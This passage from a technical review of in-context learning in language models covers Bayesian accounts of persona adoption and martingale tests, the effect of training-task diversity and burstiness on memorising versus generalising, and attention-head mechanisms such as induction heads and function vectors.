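$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The constant $b$ is the prior log odds, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence. Log odds of $\ell$ correspond to a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-\ell})$.

Suppose a persona has a prior probability of 0.001. Its log odds are $\ln(0.001/0.999)$, or about −6.9. Let $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, so that the evidence from $N$ examples equals $\sqrt{N}$. The persona becomes more likely than not when $\sqrt{N}$ passes 6.9, which happens near 48 examples. Raising the prior log odds by 2, to −4.9, lowers the crossover to about 24 examples. These numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves.

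| Examples | Evidence | Probability of persona, prior log odds −6.9 | Probability of persona, prior log odds −4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.7% | 5.2% |
| 16 | 4 | 5.2% | 28.8% |
| 24 | 4.9 | 11.8% | 49.8% |
| 36 | 6 | 28.8% | 74.9% |
| 48 | 6.9 | 50.5% | 88.3% |
| 64 | 8 | 74.9% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 10 | 95.7% | 99.4% |

These probabilities form an S-shaped curve when plotted against the evidence. Two units of evidence raise the probability from 0.1% to 0.7% at the start, but from 28.8% to 74.9% in the middle. Near 100%, two more units again change it very little. A model can therefore seem unaffected by dozens of examples and then change its behaviour quickly, even though the log odds have been rising all along.

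Diminishing returns also make the crossover sensitive to the prior. If the evidence were equal to $N$ instead of $\sqrt{N}$, the same change in the prior would move the crossover only from about seven examples to five.

Bigelow and colleagues changed the prior by activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. They made each vector by subtracting the average activation for one kind of answer from the average for the opposite kind. Adding $m$ times the vector should add $a \cdot m$ to the log odds, where $a$ is a constant:

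$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = a m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

They fitted the four constants separately for each model and dataset, using 25 different numbers of examples and 29 steering strengths, then compared the formula's predictions with the model's behaviour at strengths left out of the fit. Averaged over the five personas, the correlation was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The formula also predicted the crossover point, with correlations of 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97 for the models in the same order.

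The account also applies beyond personas. In another test, the researchers rotated the meanings of the labels positive, neutral and negative, and Llama-3.1-8B had to use them to label sentences about finance. The correlation was 0.96, though the model needed many more examples than for the personas. For traits the model was already inclined to show, such as an interest in science, the correlation fell to 0.87. Llama-3.1-70B adopted the personas after only a few examples, and the formula fitted its behaviour as well as the smaller model's.

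These correlations are less impressive than they look. Bigelow and colleagues held out some steering strengths when fitting the formula, but no numbers of examples, so they didn't test whether it could predict the model's behaviour on long prompts from its behaviour on short ones. Each data point was also an average over 100 prompts. Averaging can produce a smooth curve even when individual prompts change the model's answer abruptly at different points, and they report that the formula fits averages better than raw behaviour. Their strongest result is that the effects of examples and steering add on the log-odds scale. But the equation is a logistic regression, which could fit just as well if the model had no beliefs.

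Very large steering vectors pushed the answers towards chance even after long prompts, and steering had no clear effect on one other model, phi-4-mini-instruct. The choice between one persona and its complement is also a simple case. *Stories in Space* (2026) extends the account to a structured space of concepts, and a model's beliefs move through this space as it reads a story.

### Checking the model against itself

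A good fit can't show that a model updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) looked for a requirement of Bayesian updating they could test without knowing the model's prior. They considered exchangeable data, where the order of the observations carries no information, such as patients in a drug trial or flips of the same coin.

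Suppose a model has seen 50 flips and gives heads a probability of 0.3. It then generates 25 more flips itself and makes a new prediction. A run with many heads may raise the prediction to 0.35, and a run with few may lower it to 0.25. But the average over many such runs must stay at 0.3, because the model has received no new information about the coin. This is the martingale property. For observations $Z_1, Z_2, \ldots$ and any $k \ge 1$,

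$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

Any exact Bayesian learner that treats the data as exchangeable has this property. If a company used a model without this property to fill in the missing half of a drug trial's results, the prediction for a patient could depend on whether the model made it first or last.

Falck and colleagues tested models from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4 on coin flips, numbers from a bell curve and made-up patient records written in words. After seeing 50 flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Models failed more often when they generated 100 flips. On the bell-curve numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed after generating 50, and both models tested on the patient records deviated from the Bayesian reference. A Bayesian learner's uncertainty should also shrink at a known rate as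 data accumulate, but the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

The result rules out exact Bayesian inference in these tests. It counts less against approximate Bayesian inference, as Falck and colleagues partly anticipated. Nothing in a transformer's design enforces the martingale property, and small errors compound. A model that makes an error on 1% of steps has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. The short tests are therefore the fairest. Among these, the results for coin flips mostly support the Bayesian account, while those for bell-curve numbers count against it.

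Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran a similar check on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked a model the same question repeatedly, keeping its earlier answers in the prompt. In their example with Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt beforehand removed most of the drift, so some of the incoherence seems to be temporary. However, a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property, as they acknowledge, and repeating an answer is not the same as learning from demonstrations.

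### How close is close enough?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail the exact test, since changing the order of exchangeable examples can change their predictions. They ask instead how much accuracy the failures cost. Their measure is the average extra log loss compared with a Bayesian predictor $b$, where $q$ is the model's prediction:

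$$\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q) = \sum_y b(y) \log_2 \frac{b(y)}{q(y)}$$

Loss is measured in bits, and predicting a fair coin flip gives a loss of one bit. After 256 observations from a two-symbol source, the extra loss was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for Qwen2.5-14B. With four symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022. The researchers first mixed a 1% uniform distribution into the models' predictions. Continuing a numerical pattern was harder. For pairs of numbers related by a noisy straight line, Qwen2.5-7B's extra loss fell from 0.388 bits after 25 pairs to 0.131 after 100.

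The low loss after 256 symbols is weak evidence for Bayesian inference in particular, because by then a predictor that uses only the observed symbol frequencies would give nearly the same answer. Short sequences distinguish the two better, because simple counting gives zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet. Chlon and colleagues found that the models reserved some probability for unseen symbols and were closer to the Bayesian predictor, with the largest difference in short sequences.

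They also compared the models with a rule that adds one to every count before calculating the frequencies. After three heads in four flips, it gives heads a probability of $(3+1)/(4+2)$, or two thirds. Bayes' rule gives exactly the same predictions if every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first flip, although they class the counting rule as non-Bayesian. A learner that only counts can therefore make the same predictions as a Bayesian one.

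### Whether a prior can explain anything

The overlap raises a wider worry that, with a free choice of prior, the Bayesian account might fit almost any behaviour. It could explain slow adoption of a persona by a low prior and fast adoption by a high one. Bigelow and colleagues estimate $b$ from the same behaviour they want to explain. Their formula could still be refuted, because one value of $b$ has to work for every number of examples and every steering strength. A stricter test would estimate $b$ from the model's answers with no examples and then predict the rest of the curve.

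The exponent $\alpha$ gives the fit more freedom. Bayes' rule gives $\alpha = 0$ for independent examples with fixed likelihoods, whereas the fitted discount comes from observed learning curves. A Bayesian who thought the examples partly repeated one another would also discount them, but nobody has shown that language models discount them for that reason.

Coin flips allow a more direct check, because a model's prediction before any flips shows its prior. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models often started with biased priors but then broadly followed Bayesian updates. They attribute the remaining deviations mainly to poor priors. *BayesBench* (2026), which showed models 100 flips of coins with three different biases, reports less favourable results. Predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often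 stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. A poor prior doesn't easily explain that overconfidence, since its influence should fade as the flips accumulate.

The result of the martingale test is harder to explain away by choosing another prior, because the property holds for every prior over exchangeable data. Falck and colleagues needed a particular prior to calculate how much random variation to allow, but the choice made little difference. In one of the coin tests, replacing a uniform prior with a heavily skewed one changed the allowed range by only about 0.0001.

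A defender of the account could still change the hypotheses instead of the prior. Most text has a meaningful order, so a model might give some probability to a coin whose bias changes over time. It could then fail the test even if it updates its beliefs correctly. The prompts stated that the observations were independent, but a model might not fully rely on that. Each extra hypothesis like this saves the account but makes it harder to test.

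Models' internal activations provide another kind of evidence. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, the same kind of generator that Xie and colleagues used in their proof. Because the researchers knew each generator, they could calculate the correct posterior probabilities of its hidden states. Linear readouts recovered these probabilities from the models' activations, with peak $R^2$ values between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. A readout might pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers also altered the activations. When they intervened on the part that the readouts had identified, predictions stayed about as good as the unaltered model's, while control interventions made them much worse. This is evidence that the models use something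 close to Bayesian beliefs, at least for artificial sequences with known hidden states.

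## What kind of training produces the ability to learn from examples

The small transformers that Xie and colleagues trained failed on concepts absent from their training data, but other small transformers learn tasks that were not in theirs. To find out why, researchers train models from scratch on artificial data, where they control which tasks appear and how often.

### Learning to fit a function

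In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) set up what has become the standard experiment. It uses numbers instead of text. An input $x$ is a list of 20 random numbers, and a task is a list of 20 random coefficients, $w$. The output is each input number times its coefficient, added up:

$$f(x) = w^\top x$$

Every training sequence used a new $w$ and listed inputs with their outputs, as $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \ldots$ At each input, the transformer predicted the output from the preceding pairs, and gradient descent reduced the squared error. The model had 9.5 million weights and was trained on 32 million functions. The researchers then tested it, with its weights fixed, on functions that were not in its training data.

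The researchers scaled the error so that always answering 0 would score 1. Twenty exact examples are enough to determine 20 coefficients, so least squares, the usual method of fitting a line to data, then makes no error. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Memorised functions can't explain this, because even the closest of the 32 million training functions would have given an error of about 0.2. A model trained on only 10,000 functions did about as well, although the closest of those would have given an error of 0.5. The transformer must therefore work out the function from the examples, possibly by something like steps of gradient descent.

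The same training method works for harder families of functions, such as decision trees, which reach their output through a series of yes-or-no tests. After 100 examples from a random tree, a transformer trained on such trees had an error of 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used program for fitting trees. Part of this advantage came from prior knowledge, since every tree in training depended only on whether each input was positive or negative. When Garg and colleagues gave XGBoost just the signs, its error fell to 0.31.

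The linear model also worked on some unfamiliar prompts. When the example inputs all came from one region and the query from another, the error after 40 examples was 0.004. But making the inputs three times larger than in training raised the error to 0.58. The model had learned a procedure for fitting linear functions that worked only for inputs of roughly the size it had trained on.

### Two predictors

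*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares trained models with two ideal predictors that apply Bayes' rule to different priors. The memorising predictor's prior covers only the tasks that appeared in training, while the generalising predictor's prior covers the whole family from which those tasks came.

The difference is easiest to see with a single coefficient, the slope of a line. Suppose the outputs contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the training tasks are lines with slopes $w_1, \ldots, w_M$. The memorising predictor averages these slopes, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt:

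$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i x_j)^2\Big)$$

If the family consists of all slopes, with probabilities given by a bell curve of mean 0 and variance 1, the generalising predictor is ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls its estimate towards zero:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{gen}} = \frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\sum_j x_j^2 + \sigma^2}$$

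Suppose the training slopes are 1 and 3, and the prompt comes from a line with slope 2.5. For simplicity, every example in the prompt has $x = 1$ and $y = 2.5$, and both predictors assume a noise variance of 1.

| Examples | Memorising estimate | Generalising estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.46 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2.76 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 2.96 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 2.22 |
| 16 | 3.00 | 2.35 |
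| 64 | 3.00 | 2.46 |

With more examples, the memorising predictor assigns more probability to the wrong slope, 3, because that is the closest one it has memorised. The generalising predictor's estimates start out poor but approach the correct slope, 2.5.

The memorising predictor is better on training tasks. If the true slope were 3, its estimate after four examples would be 3.00, while the generalising predictor's would be 2.40. It is therefore puzzling that training sometimes produces models that generalise, because training reduces the loss only on training tasks and we would expect it to produce models that memorise.

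### How many tasks are enough

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks, $M$. Each task had eight coefficients, and each prompt had up to 16 noisy examples. The inputs and noise were always new, so only the tasks could repeat.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor and did poorly on new tasks. As the number grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. It then did much better than the memorising predictor on new tasks, but had a higher loss on the training tasks.

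To separate a real change of method from mere undertraining, the researchers gave the model more sequences from the same tasks. With few tasks, the extra data moved the model closer to the memorising predictor. With many, it moved the model closer to the generalising one. The effect reversed between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, which Raventós and colleagues call the task-diversity threshold. Below the threshold, then, extra data without extra tasks made the model worse at learning new tasks. (Garg and colleagues' 10,000 functions were enough for good results, but they didn't test whether much longer training would spoil them.)

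The transformer's success on new tasks can't be explained entirely by memorising so many training tasks that any new one is close to one it has seen. Near the threshold, it still did clearly better on new tasks than both the memorising predictor and a version that blurred each remembered task into a small cloud of similar ones. The threshold also rose only moderately with the size of the problem, from roughly $2^{14}$ tasks for 8 coefficients to $2^{15}$ for 16 and $2^{16}$ for 32, while the space of possible tasks grows exponentially.

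Raventós and colleagues call the result non-Bayesian because the model doesn't use the training tasks as its prior. But ridge regression is itself Bayesian, with a prior over the whole family of tasks. Their result is evidence against the assumption that a model's prior simply copies its training data, but the model could still be doing Bayesian inference with a broader prior.

### Data that resembles language

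Ordinary text isn't divided into tasks, so counting tasks does little to explain how GPT-3 came to learn from examples. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked instead at how words occur in text. A rare word tends to come in bursts. A surname, for example, may appear ten times on one page and then not again for a thousand pages. Word frequencies are also very uneven, and many words have several meanings.

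They built these properties into sequences of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence had eight labelled drawings, then a ninth for the model to label. A character kept its label throughout training, so the model could either memorise labels or find a matching drawing earlier in the sequence and copy its label. To test for in-context learning, the researchers used characters the model had not seen in training and reassigned the labels 0 and 1 in each sequence.

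In a bursty sequence, the character to be labelled had already appeared three times. Models trained on more of these sequences learned better from context and memorised less. The same happened when the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, when each character had several possible labels, and when the training data included many people's drawings of a character instead of a single drawing. All of these changes make memorising harder or make copying labels from the context more useful.

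Most of the models were good at only one of the two. Both abilities appeared together when the frequency of a character followed Zipf's law,

$$p(\text{character of rank } r) \propto r^{-\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ near 1. The second most common character then appears half as often as the most common, and the tenth a tenth as often. Frequent characters recur often enough for the model to memorise them, while the many rare ones keep copying useful. Word frequencies in many languages also have an exponent near 1, though Chan and colleagues describe the match as a coincidence.

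Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, did not learn in context from these data. But a transformer isn't always necessary, because LSTMs did learn in context when Xie and colleagues trained them on a different dataset.

The evidence from real text is weaker. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) measured burstiness in pretraining sequences and found that it correlated with better performance. But burstier sequences may also contain less distracting material, which could explain the benefit. Duplicated text also raises burstiness, and it may make a model worse.

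### An ability that can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) continued for up to 50 million. The model's ability to learn from context peaked and then disappeared, while the training loss kept falling. Every training sequence contained the information needed to copy the right label, so the model could have kept using the context without making mistakes.

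Making the model deeper did not reliably stop the ability from fading. It faded more slowly when there were more characters, or when their frequencies were moderately uneven. When the frequencies were very uneven, with a Zipf exponent of 2, it never appeared. The ability also faded when the researchers replaced the drawings with token vectors from Llama models. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the fading. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, a similar penalty lowered the number of tasks needed for generalisation, though it made the predictions less accurate.

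In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined what replaces the lost ability. They used a two-layer model and shorter sequences, with two labelled drawings before the query. In one test, they swapped the labels of the two drawings. The model followed the swapped labels early in training but gave the labels it had memorised late in training.

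Late in training, the model still depended on the prompt. Its accuracy was barely above chance when the right label was missing from the prompt. When the right label was present but attached to the wrong drawing, the model chose it over the other label in the prompt 98.7% of the time, so it was using its memory to pick a label from the prompt.

The two methods also used many of the same parts of the model's second layer. Singh and colleagues argue that the memory-based method, as it slowly developed, helped the ability to learn from context appear and then replaced it. They could also make the ability last by making the query the same drawing as one in the context, instead of another drawing of the same character. The model then had no long-run preference for memory.

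So far, the fading has appeared only in small models trained for a very long time on limited data. Large vocabularies and uneven word frequencies, both typical of language, should delay it.

### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the task-diversity threshold and the fading together. They treat a trained transformer as a mixture of the two predictors, where $s$ is the prompt, $M$ the memorising prediction and $G$ the generalising one:

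$$h(s) \approx \pi\, M(s) + (1 - \pi)\, G(s)$$

The share $\pi$ depends on the number of training tasks and the amount of training. It rises as training data accumulate, because memorising has the lower loss on training tasks. It falls as the number of tasks grows, because memorising becomes more complex when a model has to store each task separately, while the generalising predictor needs only one procedure for any number of tasks.

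Early in training there is little evidence for either predictor, so the simpler one, which generalises, dominates. As training continues, the memorising predictor's lower loss counts for more, until it takes over. This is the fading that Singh and colleagues observed. Adding tasks favours generalising because it makes memorising more complex and also less beneficial, since a large collection of tasks resembles the whole family.

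Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on linear regression, on a classification task and on guessing the mix of coloured balls in an urn. With three fitted constants, their formula closely predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training, including in conditions left out of the fit. It also made a new prediction, that doubling the number of tasks should more than double the time until memorising takes over.

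The account works well where researchers can write down both predictors in advance. Nobody can do that for web text, so researchers can't yet use the account to predict when a language model would begin to memorise.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* adds a limit on what a model can store. The study trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed number of Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. At first, the networks predicted each symbol from how often it had appeared in the sequence. What came next depended on the number of chains:

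- With few chains, the network went on to memorise them and never learned to handle new ones.
- With more, it suddenly began to count which symbol follows which, a method that works for any chain. With further training it memorised the chains after all.
- With more still, it appears to keep the general method indefinitely.

The study attributes the lower boundary to competition between two circuits, where whichever forms first dominates. The upper boundary seems to reflect a storage limit, beyond which the network can no longer encode all the chains reliably. Near the upper boundary, the time before memorising took over grew roughly with the inverse square of the distance to it, so halving the distance roughly quadrupled that time. The study presents the upper boundary as a hypothesis because no finite experiment can show that a network would never memorise. A storage limit would also explain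 why Raventós and colleagues' threshold rose when they enlarged their smallest model.

### What the training has to cover

A model that generalises within a family of tasks may still fail outside it. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025), Breslow, Mishra and colleagues distinguish between models trained directly on sequences of examples and models such as GPT-3, which acquire the ability to learn from examples by training on ordinary data. They regard the resulting abilities as different phenomena and argue that the directly trained models generalise poorly. As an example, they cite *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), in which, by their account, a model trained on linear functions and cosines failed on compositions of the two.

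Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, describe the same work as showing limited success on weighted sums of trained functions. They asked how much extra training would fix this. They trained one small transformer on five kinds of wave: $\sin x$, $\cos x$, $\sin 2x$, $\cos 2x$ and $\sin 3x$, each multiplied by a random number. For a second model, they replaced $\sin 3x$ with sums of $\sin x$ and $\sin 2x$.

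After more than 30 examples, both models fitted the single waves almost perfectly. On six combinations absent from both models' training, the first had an average squared error of 0.051 and the second 0.0017, about 30 times smaller. Training on one kind of sum was enough for the second model to fit most of the others. Products were harder, and the error kept falling as the researchers added more kinds of product to the training data. They report that even a pretrained Llama-3 struggled with combinations when its fine-tuning data included none.

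Training doesn't have to include every task, but it must show the kind of variation that the new tasks will have. Garg and colleagues found that a transformer trained to imitate small neural networks could also fit linear functions. This is consistent with the need for variation, because a linear function is a special case of such a network and so was already in the family of functions used for training.

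A language model can learn facts in training and still fail to recall them when prompted with examples. Given "Niagara Falls, Canada" and "Colosseum, Italy", then "Parthenon", a model has to infer that the answer should be a country. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, built an artificial version of this task with 256 subjects and eight types of fact. In the pretraining text, filler words between a subject and a fact indicated which type of fact would follow. The model learned the facts, but its accuracy was close to zero when a prompt gave only subject and fact pairs, without the filler words.

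The researchers then fine-tuned the model on pairs for half of the subjects, and it could also answer for the other half. The fine-tuning still worked when one to five filler words separated the pairs, although the test prompts had none. It taught the model to infer the type of fact from the examples, since the model already contained the facts themselves. GPT-3 could use pairs without such fine-tuning, perhaps because web pages contain many lists and tables.

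Fine-tuning can also make real language models worse at using examples. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 8 billion weights on translation and other tasks, placing up to five worked translations before each sentence. When they chose these translations at random, the models became worse at using relevant ones. Given an example that closely matched the sentence, these models did worse than models fine-tuned without examples in the prompt. Random examples rarely help to predict the answer, much like the non-bursty sequences in Chan and colleagues' experiments, so training with them does little to teach a model to use examples.

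Always choosing the most similar examples caused the opposite problem. The models used close matches well, but did worse when none was available and copied more from irrelevant examples. Malu and colleagues got the most consistent results by mixing three kinds of prompt: all random, all similar, and one similar example among random ones. The last kind makes the model work out which example is relevant. In translation, the benefit held across most of their 32 combinations of model, language and test set. In a database-query task, always choosing similar examples did no harm when close matches were lacking, probably because the pool was so small that many of the "similar" examples were nearly random.

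### Learning from examples without language

If repetition, variety and uneven frequency in the training data are what matter, models shouldn't need human language to learn from examples. Breslow and colleagues tested this with Evo2, a family of models of up to 40 billion weights trained mainly to predict the next letter in DNA sequences. They wrote 100 rules for transforming strings of eight bits, such as reversing the string or flipping every bit. They replaced the bits with randomly chosen DNA letters for Evo2 and with random digits for the language model Qwen3.

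Both families improved by a roughly constant amount each time the number of demonstrations doubled. With a single demonstration, Evo2 did much worse than a program that always guesses the most common output, so its later success must have come from the examples. Evo2 was best at copying and at small local changes. Qwen3 did better on rules that depended on one particular bit or on a summary of the whole string, such as whether it had more ones than zeros.

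These results are evidence against the idea that in-context learning depends on something unique to human language. They don't show that any large dataset would produce it, because genomes, like language, contain repeated sequences and recurring patterns. Evo2's strength at copying is what one would expect from training on such data.

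## What happens inside the model when it reads examples

Researchers can trace copying through a model's weights more completely than any other part of in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) attributes copying to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token, look at the token that came after it, and predict that the same token will follow again.

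### How an induction head copies

Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again. Two attention heads in different layers work together to predict B:

1. In an earlier layer, one head attends from each position to the position just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at B now includes a record that A came before.
2. In a later layer, at the second A, the induction head compares A with these records and attends to the position where the record matches, which is B's.
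3. The induction head copies B from that position, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

A procedure like this could explain how the models in Niu and colleagues' tests repeated random strings. It can also lead a model to predict the wrong word. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and models became worse at predicting "Potter" once they had induction heads.

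Some induction heads also match by meaning. In a model with 13 billion weights, Olsson and colleagues found one that helped with translation by attending to the corresponding next word in another language. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the first word was a month or a colour, the second was an animal or a fruit, and the label depended on the combination. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the right combination, compared with about 25% if it had spread its attention evenly over the four combinations.

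Fuzzy matching can label a new input, because the label is already in the prompt. With the six reviews, a head that matched the thriller to earlier praise would copy a 1, while one that matched it to earlier film reviews would copy a 0. But copying can't complete "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", because "dirty" appears nowhere in the prompt.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, this gap jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed at the same time. One-layer transformers normally show neither change, since an induction head needs the output of an earlier layer. When they changed the design so that each position could also use information about the previous token,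 one-layer models improved too.

In small models without feed-forward networks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all the improvement from context. The researchers did not remove heads from their full-size models, so the evidence there is mainly correlational. They acknowledge that something else, such as the model learning to combine its layers, could have caused both the formation of induction heads and the improvement from context.

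### A task in a single vector

To answer "dirty", a model has to carry over the relation between the words as well as the words themselves. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, looked for this relation in the vector at the prompt's last token. They gave the model a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and saved the final arrow's vector at a middle layer. Plum was a dummy query, used so that the saved vector would not depend on the real query, Corn. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's vector at the same layer with the saved one. If the saved vector contains the task, the model should answer "Yellow" with no demonstrations in its prompt.

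In symbols, the test asks whether the few-shot prediction separates into two steps:

$$f(D, x) \approx g\big(x, t(D)\big)$$

Here $t(D)$ is the task vector made from the demonstrations, and $g$ is the model applying it to the query. Across 18 simple tasks and seven open models, the procedure kept 80–90% of few-shot accuracy, compared with 10–20% when the model had neither demonstrations nor the vector.

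Hendel and colleagues also tested a vector that conflicted with the prompt. They gave a model demonstrations that mapped each letter to the next one, but inserted a vector for turning letters into capitals. The model produced the capital 77% of the time, even though it still had access to the demonstrations.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task information to particular attention heads. They first averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. They then ran the model on prompts $\tilde{D}$ with shuffled labels, replaced the output $a$ of one head with its average $\bar{a}$, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose:

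$$\text{effect} = p(y \mid \tilde{D}, x;\; a := \bar{a}) - p(y \mid \tilde{D}, x)$$

A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects. Ten of GPT-J's 448 heads were enough. The researchers added the function vector to the last token's vector about a third of the way through the model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation.

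| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The tests used only queries that each model had answered correctly when given ten proper demonstrations, so the scores measure how much of that success the vector recovers. The scores would be lower as a share of all queries.

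Function vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J had to finish a sentence about what a word means, adding the antonym vector raised how often it gave an antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%. Adding a function vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the vector triggers further computation instead of containing the answer. That computation relies on knowledge already in the weights, so function vectors explain task recognition better than task learning.

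### Which heads few-shot answers depend on

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied which kind of head matters more by removing each kind from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They replaced a head's output with its average over the task data, which removes what the head contributes to a particular prompt. They then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each.

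Removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did. But heads that score highly on one measure also tend to score fairly highly on the other, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test, leaving the strongest function-vector heads in place when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered it much more, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

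This doesn't necessarily contradict Olsson and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. When Yin and Steinhardt instead measured the gap in loss between early and late tokens, induction heads generally mattered more, though the difference shrank in larger models. Models may predict later tokens better largely because names and phrases repeat, and using that repetition is a different skill from answering a query after ten demonstrations.

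How the researchers chose the heads also favours their conclusion. They selected function-vector heads for their effect on few-shot answers, but induction heads for where they attend in repeated random text. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this bias but does not remove it. The evidence on model size covers only models with up to 7 billion weights.

Another difficulty is that other heads can compensate for those removed. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five strongest induction heads from each of several models. The models lost between 3.6% (GPT-2-large) and 63.7% of their gain from repeated text. A small loss therefore doesn't show that a removed head was unused. Compensation is less likely to explain Yin and Steinhardt's result, because they removed up to a fifth of all heads.

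Their main finding has held up in newer work. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with one that gained layers during training and one that reuses its layers. In all three, few-shot accuracy depended more on function-vector heads than on induction heads, although the two altered models relied on induction heads more than the ordinary one did. However, *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found that in three Pythia models, some function-vector heads sensitive to the demonstrations' labels push against the correct answer.

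Induction heads may still help function-vector heads to form. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but they never saw the reverse. They suggest that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one, though nobody has tested this by blocking induction heads during training.

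### When one vector is not enough

The 2023 experiments used simple tasks, and Hendel and colleagues used only tasks with one-token answers. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, tried both kinds of vector on harder tasks, using four newer models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B.

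| Task | No examples | Eight examples | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1.6 | 71.1 | 53.1 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Uppercase | 0.0 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 50.8 | 100.0 |
| Reversing a sequence | 0.0 | 48.4 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 51.6 |
| Removing duplicates | 0.0 | 37.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 28.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 37.9 | 80.1 | 41.3 | 41.7 | 75.8 |

The vectors recovered much of the benefit of examples on translation but little on the last three tasks. They did help with at least one harder task, removing duplicates, which Qwen3-8B did correctly 57.0% of the time with a function vector and 76.6% of the time with examples.

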